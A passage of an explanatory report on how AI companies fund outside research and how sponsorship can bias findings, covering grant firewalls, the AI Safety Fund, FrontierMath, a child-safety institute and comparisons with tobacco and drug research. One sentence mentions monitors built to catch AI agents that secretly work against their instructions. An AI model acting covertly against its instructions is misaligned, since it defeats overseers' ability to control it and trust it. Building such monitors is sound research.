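Some of the pledges are earmarked for particular subjects, even if someone else chooses the individual projects. OpenAI offered up to $1m in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its models. OpenAI's offer is the more sensitive of the two because the research could include tests of its own models, although few universities would be keen to buy $1m of access themselves. NAIRR applicants ask for particular resources, so they at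 least know which company is supplying them.

Nvidia has since made a larger contribution to a single recipient. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia announced $152m for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to build open AI models for scientists. NSF is providing $75m and Nvidia $77m, so a company is funding just over half of what many people will think of as a government project.

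Nvidia can benefit from this without influencing any findings. Ai2 will build models on Nvidia's hardware and publish how it did so, and other scientists will probably use similar hardware when they build on the work. A selection firewall would not prevent that. The arrangement may still be a fair deal for the public, because Ai2 publishes far more about its models than most AI companies do, and $75m alone would have paid for a much smaller project. The main worry is that Ai2 would find it awkward to publish research that embarrassed Nvidia, or to switch to a rival's chips halfway through.

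### The alcohol trial

The best-known failure of this kind of arrangement was in medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, planned a $100m trial of moderate drinking. Researchers would ask about 7,800 people to have either one alcoholic drink a day or none, and compare their rates of heart disease and diabetes. Five large drinks companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken and Diageo, pledged about two-thirds of the cost.

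The companies paid through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that Congress set up to raise private money for NIH's work. The foundation was supposed to keep the companies out of designing and running the trial, and NIH was to choose the researchers through its usual competition.

In March 2018 The New York Times reported that officials from NIH's alcohol institute and outside scientists had met drinks executives in 2013 and 2014, before NIH invited any proposals, to ask them to support the trial. They suggested that it could show that moderate drinking was healthy. One of the scientists, Kenneth Mukamal, later led the trial. NIH generally forbids its staff to solicit donations.

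A group of advisers to NIH's director investigated and found that staff had hidden the meetings from colleagues and that the early contacts had given Mukamal's team an unfair advantage in the competition. The group also said the trial was too small and too short to detect an increase in cancer, one of the main risks of drinking, so it could have shown benefits while missing that harm. NIH closed the trial in June 2018, when only about 100 people had enrolled.

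The money had gone through the proper channel, but the firewall failed because the companies and the researchers had already discussed what the trial would be before the foundation stood between them. The companies also didn't need a vote on the proposals, since they could refuse to pay for a trial whose design they disliked, and the officials who wanted the money knew that.

NSF's programme with Amazon also grew out of early conversations with a company, but NSF wrote openly about them, and nobody is known to have promised Amazon a result. The drinks companies were paying for one trial with one design, whereas NSF funded many small projects on a broad subject, so Amazon would have had to sway dozens of separate research teams to get the findings it wanted.

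### What a selection firewall leaves open

A selection firewall prevents the most direct kind of influence, because a company can't reward researchers it likes or turn down ones who have criticised it. Amazon also couldn't read the proposals, so it couldn't find out early who was planning to test its products or borrow ideas from rejected applicants. The Alignment Project would be easier to trust if AISI adopted the same rule for its company backers. AISI would lose little by doing so, especially as OpenAI says it plays no part in selection anyway.

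The rule can't protect the choice of topic, because someone has to choose the topic before there are any proposals to select. The Alignment Project handled this better than NSF, at least with its largest known company donor. Amazon helped to conceive NSF's fairness programme, whereas OpenAI joined the Alignment Project after AISI had published the topics and received applications. AWS and Anthropic, however, were there from the launch. A public funder could routinely settle its topics before inviting companies to contribute. Some companies would probably give less, or nothing, and the funder would have to decide whether the independence was worth the lost money.

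A firewall doesn't deal with in-kind support either. AISI advertised AWS's computing as allowing experiments "beyond typical academic reach". That is a real benefit, but it also means many of the researchers could not continue without it. Researchers who depend on a company's cloud credits or access to its models need its goodwill for as long as the work lasts, whereas those with a cash grant no longer need the donor once they have spent the money. Public funders can reduce this dependence by getting computing from several suppliers or buying some themselves, but that doesn't help someone studying one particular company's model.

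Researchers also think about their next grant. Most Alignment Project grants last between six months and two years, after which researchers need new funding in a field where a few companies are both major funders and major employers. NSF's call for fairness proposals told applicants about Amazon's research awards as another possible source of funding. This gives researchers an incentive to avoid displeasing these companies, even if nobody threatens them. A company can weaken that incentive by committing its money several years ahead, as Amazon did when it agreed to fund three years of the fairness programme, but a researcher with a three-year grant still has to apply for another one when it ends.

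## How company money reaches researchers through gifts and non-profits

A public programme has to publish a call for proposals, so anyone can read at least some of its terms. AI companies that give privately don't have to publish their terms, though some do. Private routes differ most in who knows that a company paid.

### Gifts to university laboratories

Google, Amazon and several other technology companies run award programmes for academics and usually pay the winners with unrestricted gifts. A professor sends in a short proposal, company staff review it, and the company pays the university, which credits the money to the professor's laboratory. Google has given early-career professors up to $60,000 each. Amazon also gives cloud credits. The companies get no rights to inventions, and professors can generally change the direction of their research partway through.

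A gift is "unrestricted" only in how the researcher can use it after the company pays. By then the company has read the proposals and chosen which to fund, which NSF stopped Amazon from doing in the fairness programme. A researcher could apply to that programme in spring and send much the same idea to Amazon's own reviewers in autumn.

Researchers have good reasons to like gifts. A research contract with a company can take months to negotiate, and the company may want to see papers before publication. A gift avoids both problems, and universities usually take a smaller share of it for overheads. Once the money arrives, a laboratory with a gift is probably freer than one with a contract, though it may lose some of that freedom when it needs another gift.

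Companies often publish the names of award winners, but less often the amounts. Universities tend to handle gifts through their fundraising offices, which is one reason the reporting that applies to research contracts doesn't cover them. Outsiders then have to rely on the researcher's own CV and acknowledgements. In 2017 The Wall Street Journal used public-records requests to get professors' emails about money from Google. It reported that the company had paid academics between $5,000 and $400,000 for work on policy questions in which it had a stake, and that some of them had not disclosed the money. A law professor at the University of Illinois had received $18,830, with no conditions from Google, and published without mentioning the company, which he told the newspaper was an oversight. The newspaper could get such emails because state universities must answer records requests, which private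 universities such as Stanford and MIT can refuse.

### A fund that lost its independent manager

Companies can also pool their money and have someone else distribute it. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this with a fund set up through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they had founded that summer. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at over $10m and also lists four philanthropic backers: Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor. The Forum does not say how much each of the eight gave, so outsiders cannot work out the companies' share.

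At first, the fund was run for the companies by the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in bringing opposing sides together on policy questions. When the first grants went out in 2024, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the "independent administrator". But the fund was never completely separate from the companies. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives, but also said Meridian would draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies.

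In June 2025, Meridian, the contractor that managed the fund, announced that it was closing. The Forum took over the fund and has managed it directly since. An industry association therefore now distributes the industry's money, an arrangement the founders had tried hard to avoid. The Forum could have hired another manager, but with perhaps half the fund left, it may not have thought this worthwhile.

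The fund asked for proposals for its second round of grants in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge, and the Frontier Model Forum announced the winners in December 2025. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 organisations, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received more than $5m between them. The average grant was therefore more than $450,000, a large sum for a university laboratory. Four winners were universities (Caltech, Toronto, Illinois and Morgan State). The others included Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their instructions, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks that could cause large-scale harm.

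The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers or disclose the size of individual grants. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks, and it will presumably decide what counts as a bottleneck.

This arrangement is still fairly open by the standards of private funding, since anyone can find the funders' names in a minute. But a paper from Toronto that acknowledges the "AI Safety Fund" contains no company's name, and a reader who doesn't know the fund could easily take it for a charity.

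### FrontierMath

With the AI Safety Fund, at least the grantees knew who was paying. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that measures AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. Epoch kept the problems private so that AI companies could not train their models on the answers, and journalists reported this as one of the benchmark's main strengths. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, when earlier models had solved under 2%. The public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. Epoch revised its paper to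 credit OpenAI but did not yet explain what OpenAI could see.

In January 2025 a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that contributors had not been told about the funding even on 20 December, and that some of the paper's authors probably did not know. Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned and could see along with their solutions. Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 so that it could test models on answers no AI developer had. Epoch was still finishing that set when it published the explanation, so the set had not been ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anybody else.

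OpenAI therefore had questions and answers that its rivals lacked. Even a company that never trains on a test can learn a lot from having these, such as which kinds of problem its model keeps getting wrong. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. When Epoch ran the public version of o3 the following April, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power, so the gap between the two results doesn't prove cheating, but it does suggest that Epoch was willing to publish a result unfavorable to its funder.

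Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the launch in November and got it shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI was responsible for that delay. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was behind the work. Epoch admitted that many of them were unaware and that it should have told them more systematically. Some people who would happily write problems for an independent test would not want to help a particular company build a better model, and they could not refuse for that reason without knowing a company was involved.

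Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they joined, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also revealed that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for the pilot. OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems, and Epoch applied the promise to that work.

### An institute that tests its funders' products

The Youth AI Safety Institute named its company backers on its first day. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for telling parents which films suit which ages, launched the institute in May 2026 to test the AI products that children use and publish the results. It compares the idea to crash-test ratings for cars. CNN reported, in a story that KRDO republished, that the institute would start with $20m a year.

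Common Sense Media (2026) listed Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related" funders, and the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers among the philanthropic ones. The institute now states on its website that some funders make products it tests, which is more candid than most organisations are. It does not give amounts, however, so the companies could be paying for a tenth of the work or most of it.

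The line between philanthropic and industry-related funders is also less clear than it looks. Common Sense Media has since added the Bezos Family Foundation to the philanthropic list, although that family's fortune comes from Amazon, which also sells AI products. Common Sense Media rightly called the OpenAI Foundation industry-related, but a database that sorts funders by legal form would put it with the charities because it is a non-profit. The foundation controls OpenAI, and *OpenAI Report Card*, which was produced by campaigners, reports that all but two of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

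The funders have no say over standards, research or results. A conflict-of-interest policy keeps current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations off the advisory board. Who counts as an affiliate is open to some interpretation, because one partner is a laboratory at Stanford's medical school and one adviser teaches in Stanford's engineering school. Former employees can join, and John Giannandrea, who ran AI at Apple and before that at Google, has done so. Probably few people understand these products without having worked for a company that makes them.

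A promise of independence means little until the results are bad for a funder, and this one was tested within five months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October after finding failures in five areas. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reported that most of the safeguards did not work and that the chatbot did not alert parents when users talked about self-harm or suicide. Common Sense Media advised people under 18 not to use it.

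That is about as harsh as a rating can be, and harsher than the "high risk" rating Common Sense Media had given ChatGPT-5 earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The OpenAI Foundation's money did not buy a lenient review, and the institute still listed the foundation as a funder in December. A stricter test of the institute's independence will come when its funders decide whether to renew, since it has a budget of $20m a year and staff to pay.

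An institute like this one can also pass money on to other researchers. In July, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center launched a research programme on young people and AI in collaboration with the institute, which it described in *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026). A collaboration need not involve payment, but if this one did, the institute would be another intermediary between the companies and the researchers.

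### Donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors

In all the cases so far, a determined reader could eventually identify the company, but a donor-advised fund can make that impossible. The donor pays cash or shares into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction that year and recommends grants later, perhaps much later. The charity makes the grants in its own name. Legally it decides where the money goes, but it nearly always follows the donor's recommendation. The donor can usually choose whether the recipient learns who was behind the grant.

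American charities that run donor-advised funds must list their grants in their annual tax returns. However, one return may cover thousands of these funds, and the charity doesn't have to show which fund each grant came from. A private foundation, by contrast, must publish the names of both its large donors and its grantees. If a foundation pays into a donor-advised fund, public records show that payment but not which grants it went on to support. The source of those grants becomes public only if the donor or recipient chooses to disclose it, or if a court case or leak reveals it.

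Most people use these accounts because they want an easy way to give away shares or avoid requests for money, not because they are hiding anything. Nobody publishes a figure for how much AI research depends on these accounts. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety donations is on hold until AI companies list their shares, so that dependence may well grow.

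A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that lends its legal status to a project that has none of its own. Donors pay the sponsor, which keeps the accounts, employs the staff and usually takes a fee. Epoch AI spent its first years as a sponsored project of a charity called Rethink Priorities. The arrangement lets a small group of researchers start work in weeks instead of waiting for their own charitable status. But it makes funding harder to trace, because a donor's tax return may name only the sponsor, and the sponsor's return combines the project's money with the rest of its funds. The Youth AI Safety Institute is part of Common Sense Media, not a sponsored project, but the effect on the accounts is similar.

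A project can fix much of this by publishing its own list of donations. Epoch AI's *Support us* gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7m from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and an earlier $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. Few organisations in the field disclose as much. But readers can't learn from the list that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $451,000 in October 2026, mostly passes on Jaan Tallinn's money.

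### A coalition that left out its sponsor

The clearest recent example of a company hiding its funding comes from politics. In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a group campaigning for child-safety rules in California, and that organisations had endorsed the group's proposals without knowing this. Some headlines made it sound like a research scandal, but the groups described in Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* were child-safety campaigners whom the coalition had asked for endorsements. The case involved no research findings and is useful here only because the Standard documented the technique so well.

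In January, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI publicly announced that they had merged two competing ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10m to promote the measure. OpenAI's lawyers set up the coalition backing it as a separate committee.

OpenAI's name then gradually disappeared from the coalition's materials, according to the Standard's account, which Zukas (2026) retells in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*. In February the coalition's emails to child-safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. By March the campaign had moved from the ballot measure to a set of general principles, and the small print naming OpenAI was gone. The coalition's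 website did not mention OpenAI on its homepage or its membership page. Two of the 14 listed members resigned when they found out about OpenAI's role, and a third heard about it from the Standard's reporter. One non-profit leader told the newspaper that the emails were "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them lies. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company filed with California's campaign finance regulator on 22 January, listed the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". It also traced the ownership of the OpenAI company that was paying to its parent and on to Microsoft. Anyone who searched the regulator's files could have found the form two months before the coalition's public launch. The people reading the emails had no reason to search, because the emails already seemed to show who the sponsor was.

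So the coalition could obscure its funder without filing anything false, by taking a new name and having a trusted partner represent it publicly. A research funder could do the same even more easily, because no regulator keeps a comparable record of who sponsors a study.

### "Grantwashing"

A company can also be open about its money and still attract suspicion. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2m for outside research on AI and mental health. At the time, it was being sued by the family of a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps (2025) argued that technology companies under scrutiny tend to offer researchers a small sum but withhold the information they need, so that the company looks concerned while the studies are too weak to be conclusive.

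The complaint about data is much harder to answer than the complaint about the sum. $2m is little for a company of OpenAI's size, but it could pay for several decent studies. To learn whether a chatbot leaves vulnerable people worse off, though, a researcher would ideally see what it said to them over several months. Only the company has those records, and more money would not replace them.

OpenAI made a more generous offer in September 2026, when it put up $5m for research on how AI affects teenagers, with awards of up to $1m. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) points out that reviewers would score proposals partly on whether they could produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favourable" to AI providers. That criterion is sensible, though OpenAI would be applying it to research on its own products. The article's main objection is to the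 timing. Applications opened three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, and winners would hear by mid-November. By the time anyone has results, millions of teenagers may have used the product for a year or more. OpenAI could have delayed the rollout, although researchers could also have started earlier.

In November OpenAI pledged another $2m, separate from the mental health money, to a research network on children and AI. This time it is not paying researchers directly. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms are good, and would be better if the network also published what data OpenAI agrees to share.

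Researchers who take company money, however, describe real benefits. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI agreed to fund it. OpenAI also supplied technical expertise, and Epoch argued that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more influence in the field. Without OpenAI, FrontierMath might have been smaller or might not have existed. Even SmarterArticles concedes that research on teenagers and chatbots is not well funded either. People who object to a particular grant should say who else would pay for the work. Often another funder exists, usually a government, but its money may take years to arrive.

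### The Council for Tobacco Research

Critics of company-funded research nearly always bring up tobacco, and Abdalla and Abdalla built their paper around the comparison. The organisation they have in mind began in January 1954, when American cigarette makers, alarmed by studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, advertised in hundreds of newspapers, promising to pay for independent research into the question. They created the organisation with the help of a public relations firm, and it became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Over four decades it gave university scientists roughly $300m.

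A board of respected outside scientists chose most of the grants, and much of the work was sound, but little of it examined whether cigarettes cause cancer. The council's first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, thought heredity was a more promising explanation, and the council paid for a great deal of basic biology. The industry could then point to this research and tell the public that scientists were still investigating the question. From the mid-1960s, a second stream of money funded "special projects", which the industry's lawyers chose, often to develop friendly expert witnesses. The companies agreed to close the council in 1998 as part of their settlement with the American states, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had used it to deceive the public.

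AI funding resembles this in some ways. Rival companies pool their money in the AI Safety Fund, and an industry body distributes it to respectable universities. The tobacco case also shows that a funder can influence research without corrupting any scientists, by choosing which questions to fund.

The comparison with tobacco does not hold for the funders' motives. Tobacco companies' internal documents show that they knew a great deal about the danger of their product while publicly denying it. No such documents have emerged about AI companies' research grants. Several of these companies say openly that their technology could be catastrophic, and they pay people to look for ways it could go wrong. The tobacco industry never kept funding a laboratory that had told children not to use tobacco. However, the tobacco documents became public only because of lawsuits, decades after the events, so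 the absence of similar documents in a field as young as AI is weak reassurance.

AI companies have more power over researchers than tobacco companies did in one respect, because they control access to some of what researchers need to study. A scientist in 1960 could buy cigarettes and study smokers without asking anyone's permission. Researchers can buy a chatbot subscription today, but they need the company's permission to see other people's conversations or examine unreleased models.

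The council's grantees generally thanked it by name in their papers, and because the name included "tobacco", readers knew who had paid for the research. But the acknowledgments did not show which projects the lawyers had chosen, or how many scientists with questions more awkward for the industry had never received a grant.

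## How funding can bias a field of research without dishonest researchers

A company can change what a field concludes without anyone faking a result. It can publish only favorable results, choose study designs that are unlikely to find harm, pay for research on other causes of a problem, or support scientists whose methods already suit its interests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes these tactics and argues that technology companies already use them. Most of its examples come from social media, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examines that field's industry ties in more detail. Like social media companies, AI companies hold the data that outsiders would need to check their products.

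### Publishing, design and distraction

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published studies suggesting that Facebook helps people through grief and improves their well-being. Those findings may all be right. But a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked documents showing that Meta had also studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health and kept the results private.

Companies can be just as selective about publishing studies of their attempts to fix a problem. Facebook employees reported in a paper that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts in 2020. Hate speech peaked and then declined on every platform around that time, so it might have fallen on Facebook without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and it would be surprising if every measure had worked. Nobody outside the company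 can count its unpublished studies, so selective publication is hard to prove or measure.

Researchers also decide how strong a result must be before they count it. They usually calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none, and accept results below 0.05. Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Later, Meta and outside academics studied what happened when people stopped using the platform before the 2020 US election. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the effect as not significant, though it would have counted under the 0.1 limit.

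This is less damning than it sounds, because correcting for many tests is good practice and only one of the two studies was purely internal. But it shows that an ordinary, defensible choice can decide whether a product appears to have an effect. A company can also try several designs in private before it publishes one. Some common designs are weak at finding harm whoever uses them. For example, many experiments ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks, but harms that build up over years may not disappear that quickly.

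Companies can distract from harms their products may contribute to by paying for good research on other causes. Coca-Cola has funded work on how inactivity causes obesity, and tobacco companies promoted work on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Both links are real. Facebook produced a study arguing that users' own choices did more than its algorithm to cause political polarisation. An AI company could similarly pay for studies of how people misuse chatbots but not of how the company designs them.

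Companies can also decide who gets access. In the election research, Meta had to approve every experimental design, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". Around the time of the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the journals' reviewers, so the academics studied a platform with less harmful content than usual.

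Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples show that these things happen, but not how often.

### Industrial selection

In the least obvious mechanism, a company biases a field without hiding or distorting anything. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains this with a disaster in heart medicine. In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors hoped to prevent heart attacks with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, but researchers disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

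Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth didn't change his methods, and the companies kept funding him. He published a great deal and chaired a conference on how the American drug regulator should judge such drugs. Counting heartbeats became the normal method, even among researchers with no company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

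Morganroth could honestly say that the companies had not influenced his views, because he held them before the companies hired him. Holman and Bruner call this *industrial selection*, in which a company looks for researchers whose methods already favour its product and gives them the means to do more research.

Suppose 100 laboratories study whether a chatbot harms its users, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty follow users for a year and find harm 80% of the time, while the other fifty follow users for one week and find harm 20% of the time. The first group reports harm in 40 papers and the second in 10, so half of all papers report harm.

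Now the chatbot's maker gives the one-week laboratories enough money to double their output. They publish 100 papers, of which 20 report harm. Across the field, 60 of 150 papers, or 40%, report harm. Every laboratory still uses its original method and reports exactly what it finds.

The effect can grow as researchers retire. If new laboratories learn their methods from old ones in proportion to how much the old ones publish, two-thirds of the new laboratories will adopt the one-week test. Once they have replaced all the original laboratories, only 32% of papers will report harm if the company is still paying. If the company stops paying, the figure will rise only to 40%, not back to 50%, because there will be twice as many one-week laboratories as year-long ones.

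Holman and Bruner tested the same idea in a computer simulation. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each researcher tries whichever treatment seems better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The researchers judge success in slightly different ways, and some of their methods make the worse treatment look better.

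The worse treatment is the company's product. The company funds any researcher whose method makes the product appear to work more often than 0.45 + T, where T is a threshold the company sets. In the main simulations T was 0.03, so the product had to appear to work more than 48% of the time. Funded researchers run more trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing one. The chance of copying a particular researcher is that researcher's share of the total output of everyone the newcomer could copy.

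In Holman and Bruner's simulation, differences in method sometimes led researchers to the wrong treatment even without a company. Company funding made this more likely, and the likelihood rose with the amount of money. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no such effect because the company had nobody to favour. Holman and Bruner programmed the researchers to ignore the money, so it could not have corrupted them.

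The simulation is much simpler than real science. In it, the company knows exactly how each method will turn out, and nobody asks whether a method is any good. Real scientists argue about methods constantly, and a better trial in heart medicine eventually overturned the consensus, with several industry-funded researchers in leading roles. So the model shows that selection alone can mislead a field, but not how often this happens.

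### What an intermediary changes

An intermediary can prevent this effect. Suppose the chatbot's maker instead gives its money to a foundation, which invites proposals from all 100 laboratories and chooses on merit. If both kinds of laboratory write equally good proposals, each kind gets half the money. The company's money then pays for more research, but half of all papers still report harm.

But the foundation will pass the bias on if the company picks the topic. If the grants are for research on "the immediate effects of chatbots", the one-week laboratories will win most of them, however fair the reviewers are. The company could also choose a foundation whose reviewers already prefer quick experiments. It wouldn't need to name a laboratory, and the foundation's staff might not realise why the company chose them.

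Independent funding doesn't always make a field more accurate either. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their simulation. When it rewarded the most productive researchers, the field became less accurate, because company money had already made some researchers more productive. The field became considerably more accurate if the funder ignored company-paid work when judging productivity. Public grants may have made research on the heart drugs less accurate in the same way, since many of the researchers with company funding also won grants from the National Institutes of Health.

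The table applies these rules to the 100 laboratories. Each funder pays for 50 extra papers.

| Who pays, and for what | Year-long papers | One-week papers | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays for extra papers | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The company funds one-week laboratories | 50 | 100 | 40% |
| A foundation spends the company's money evenly across all laboratories | 75 | 75 | 50% |
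| A foundation spends the company's money on a topic that suits one-week tests | 50 | 100 | 40% |
| The company funds one-week laboratories, and a public funder rewards whoever publishes most | 50 | 150 | 35% |
| The company funds one-week laboratories, and a public funder ignores company-paid papers when it compares output | 75 | 125 | 42.5% |

A public funder can ignore company-paid papers only if it can recognise them. If a company paid through a foundation and the paper acknowledges only the foundation, the public funder will count it as independent work and may reward the laboratory for it. Undisclosed indirect funding therefore hinders the remedy that worked in the simulation.

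The tobacco industry provided something close to a real test of how funding can bias a field. In 1988, three American cigarette companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research. TobaccoTactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* quotes one of its aims, which was to "expand interest beyond the misplaced emphasis solely on environmental tobacco smoke" (second-hand smoke). Scientists reviewed and chose some of the center's projects, while tobacco executives awarded funding to others directly.

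*Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) compared projects chosen by executives with projects chosen through peer review. The executives' projects were more likely to deal with second-hand smoke, to support the industry's position and to be cited in its arguments against smoking restrictions. Peer review therefore seems to have made a difference. But the analysis also suggests that the companies may have funded the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and turn attention to other indoor pollutants. Reviewers could keep the executives' preferred projects out of their half of the programme, but they were still working for a center that existed to draw attention away from second-hand smoke.

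### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Medicine has much better evidence on the effects of sponsorship than AI does. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, one reason is that most clinical trial reports declare who paid, so analysts can sort them cleanly by funder and compare the results.

The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Studies with company sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to do so. Only four papers compared findings about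 harms, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. Cochrane's reviewers inferred that sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks miss. *Industry Funding by Itself Is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) objects to marking a study down just because a company paid for it, although it too regards vested interests as the main threat to the trustworthiness of such studies. Both positions can be right, since a group of studies may be biased even when no individual study has an identifiable flaw.

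Comparisons like Cochrane's can't by themselves show that the money caused the difference, because companies might test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

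Across all the drugs, the same drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial. Most of this gap arose because companies tended to publish the trials in which their drug did well and leave others unpublished. The gap was smaller after leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice. Oostrom also confirmed that companies test better drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with. A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials therefore reflects both real differences in drug quality and bias.

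Industry-sponsored studies do not always report more favourable results than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drug. Results were favourable in 47% of the company-sponsored studies and 72% of the others, though with so few studies the difference could be due to chance. A company may want accurate results from animal studies before it pays for expensive trials in people. AI companies could have a similar motive when they test a model before release, because they would rather find a serious fault themselves than have customers find it.

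The most extreme numbers come from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded it was harmless. Assessors who did not know the authors' names or what Barnes and Bero were testing rated the quality of each review. After adjusting for quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of concluding that second-hand smoke was harmless were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. The plausible range was 16 to 477, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the low end is a large difference.

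Here too, the correlation has more than one possible explanation. The industry may have changed some authors' minds, or it may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, a review could easily have misled a reader who didn't know about the ties.

### Evidence from AI research

Studies of AI research funding have mostly measured influence and choice of topic, not findings. Gnewuch and colleagues compared citations by funding source in the same study of 49,811 conference papers that produced the funding shares given earlier. In 2018–2022, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that listed no funder.

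That is a large gap, but money may explain only part of it. Companies also produce software and datasets that other researchers cite when they use them, and recruit people who are already well known. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. Squaring that correlation shows that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% they report.

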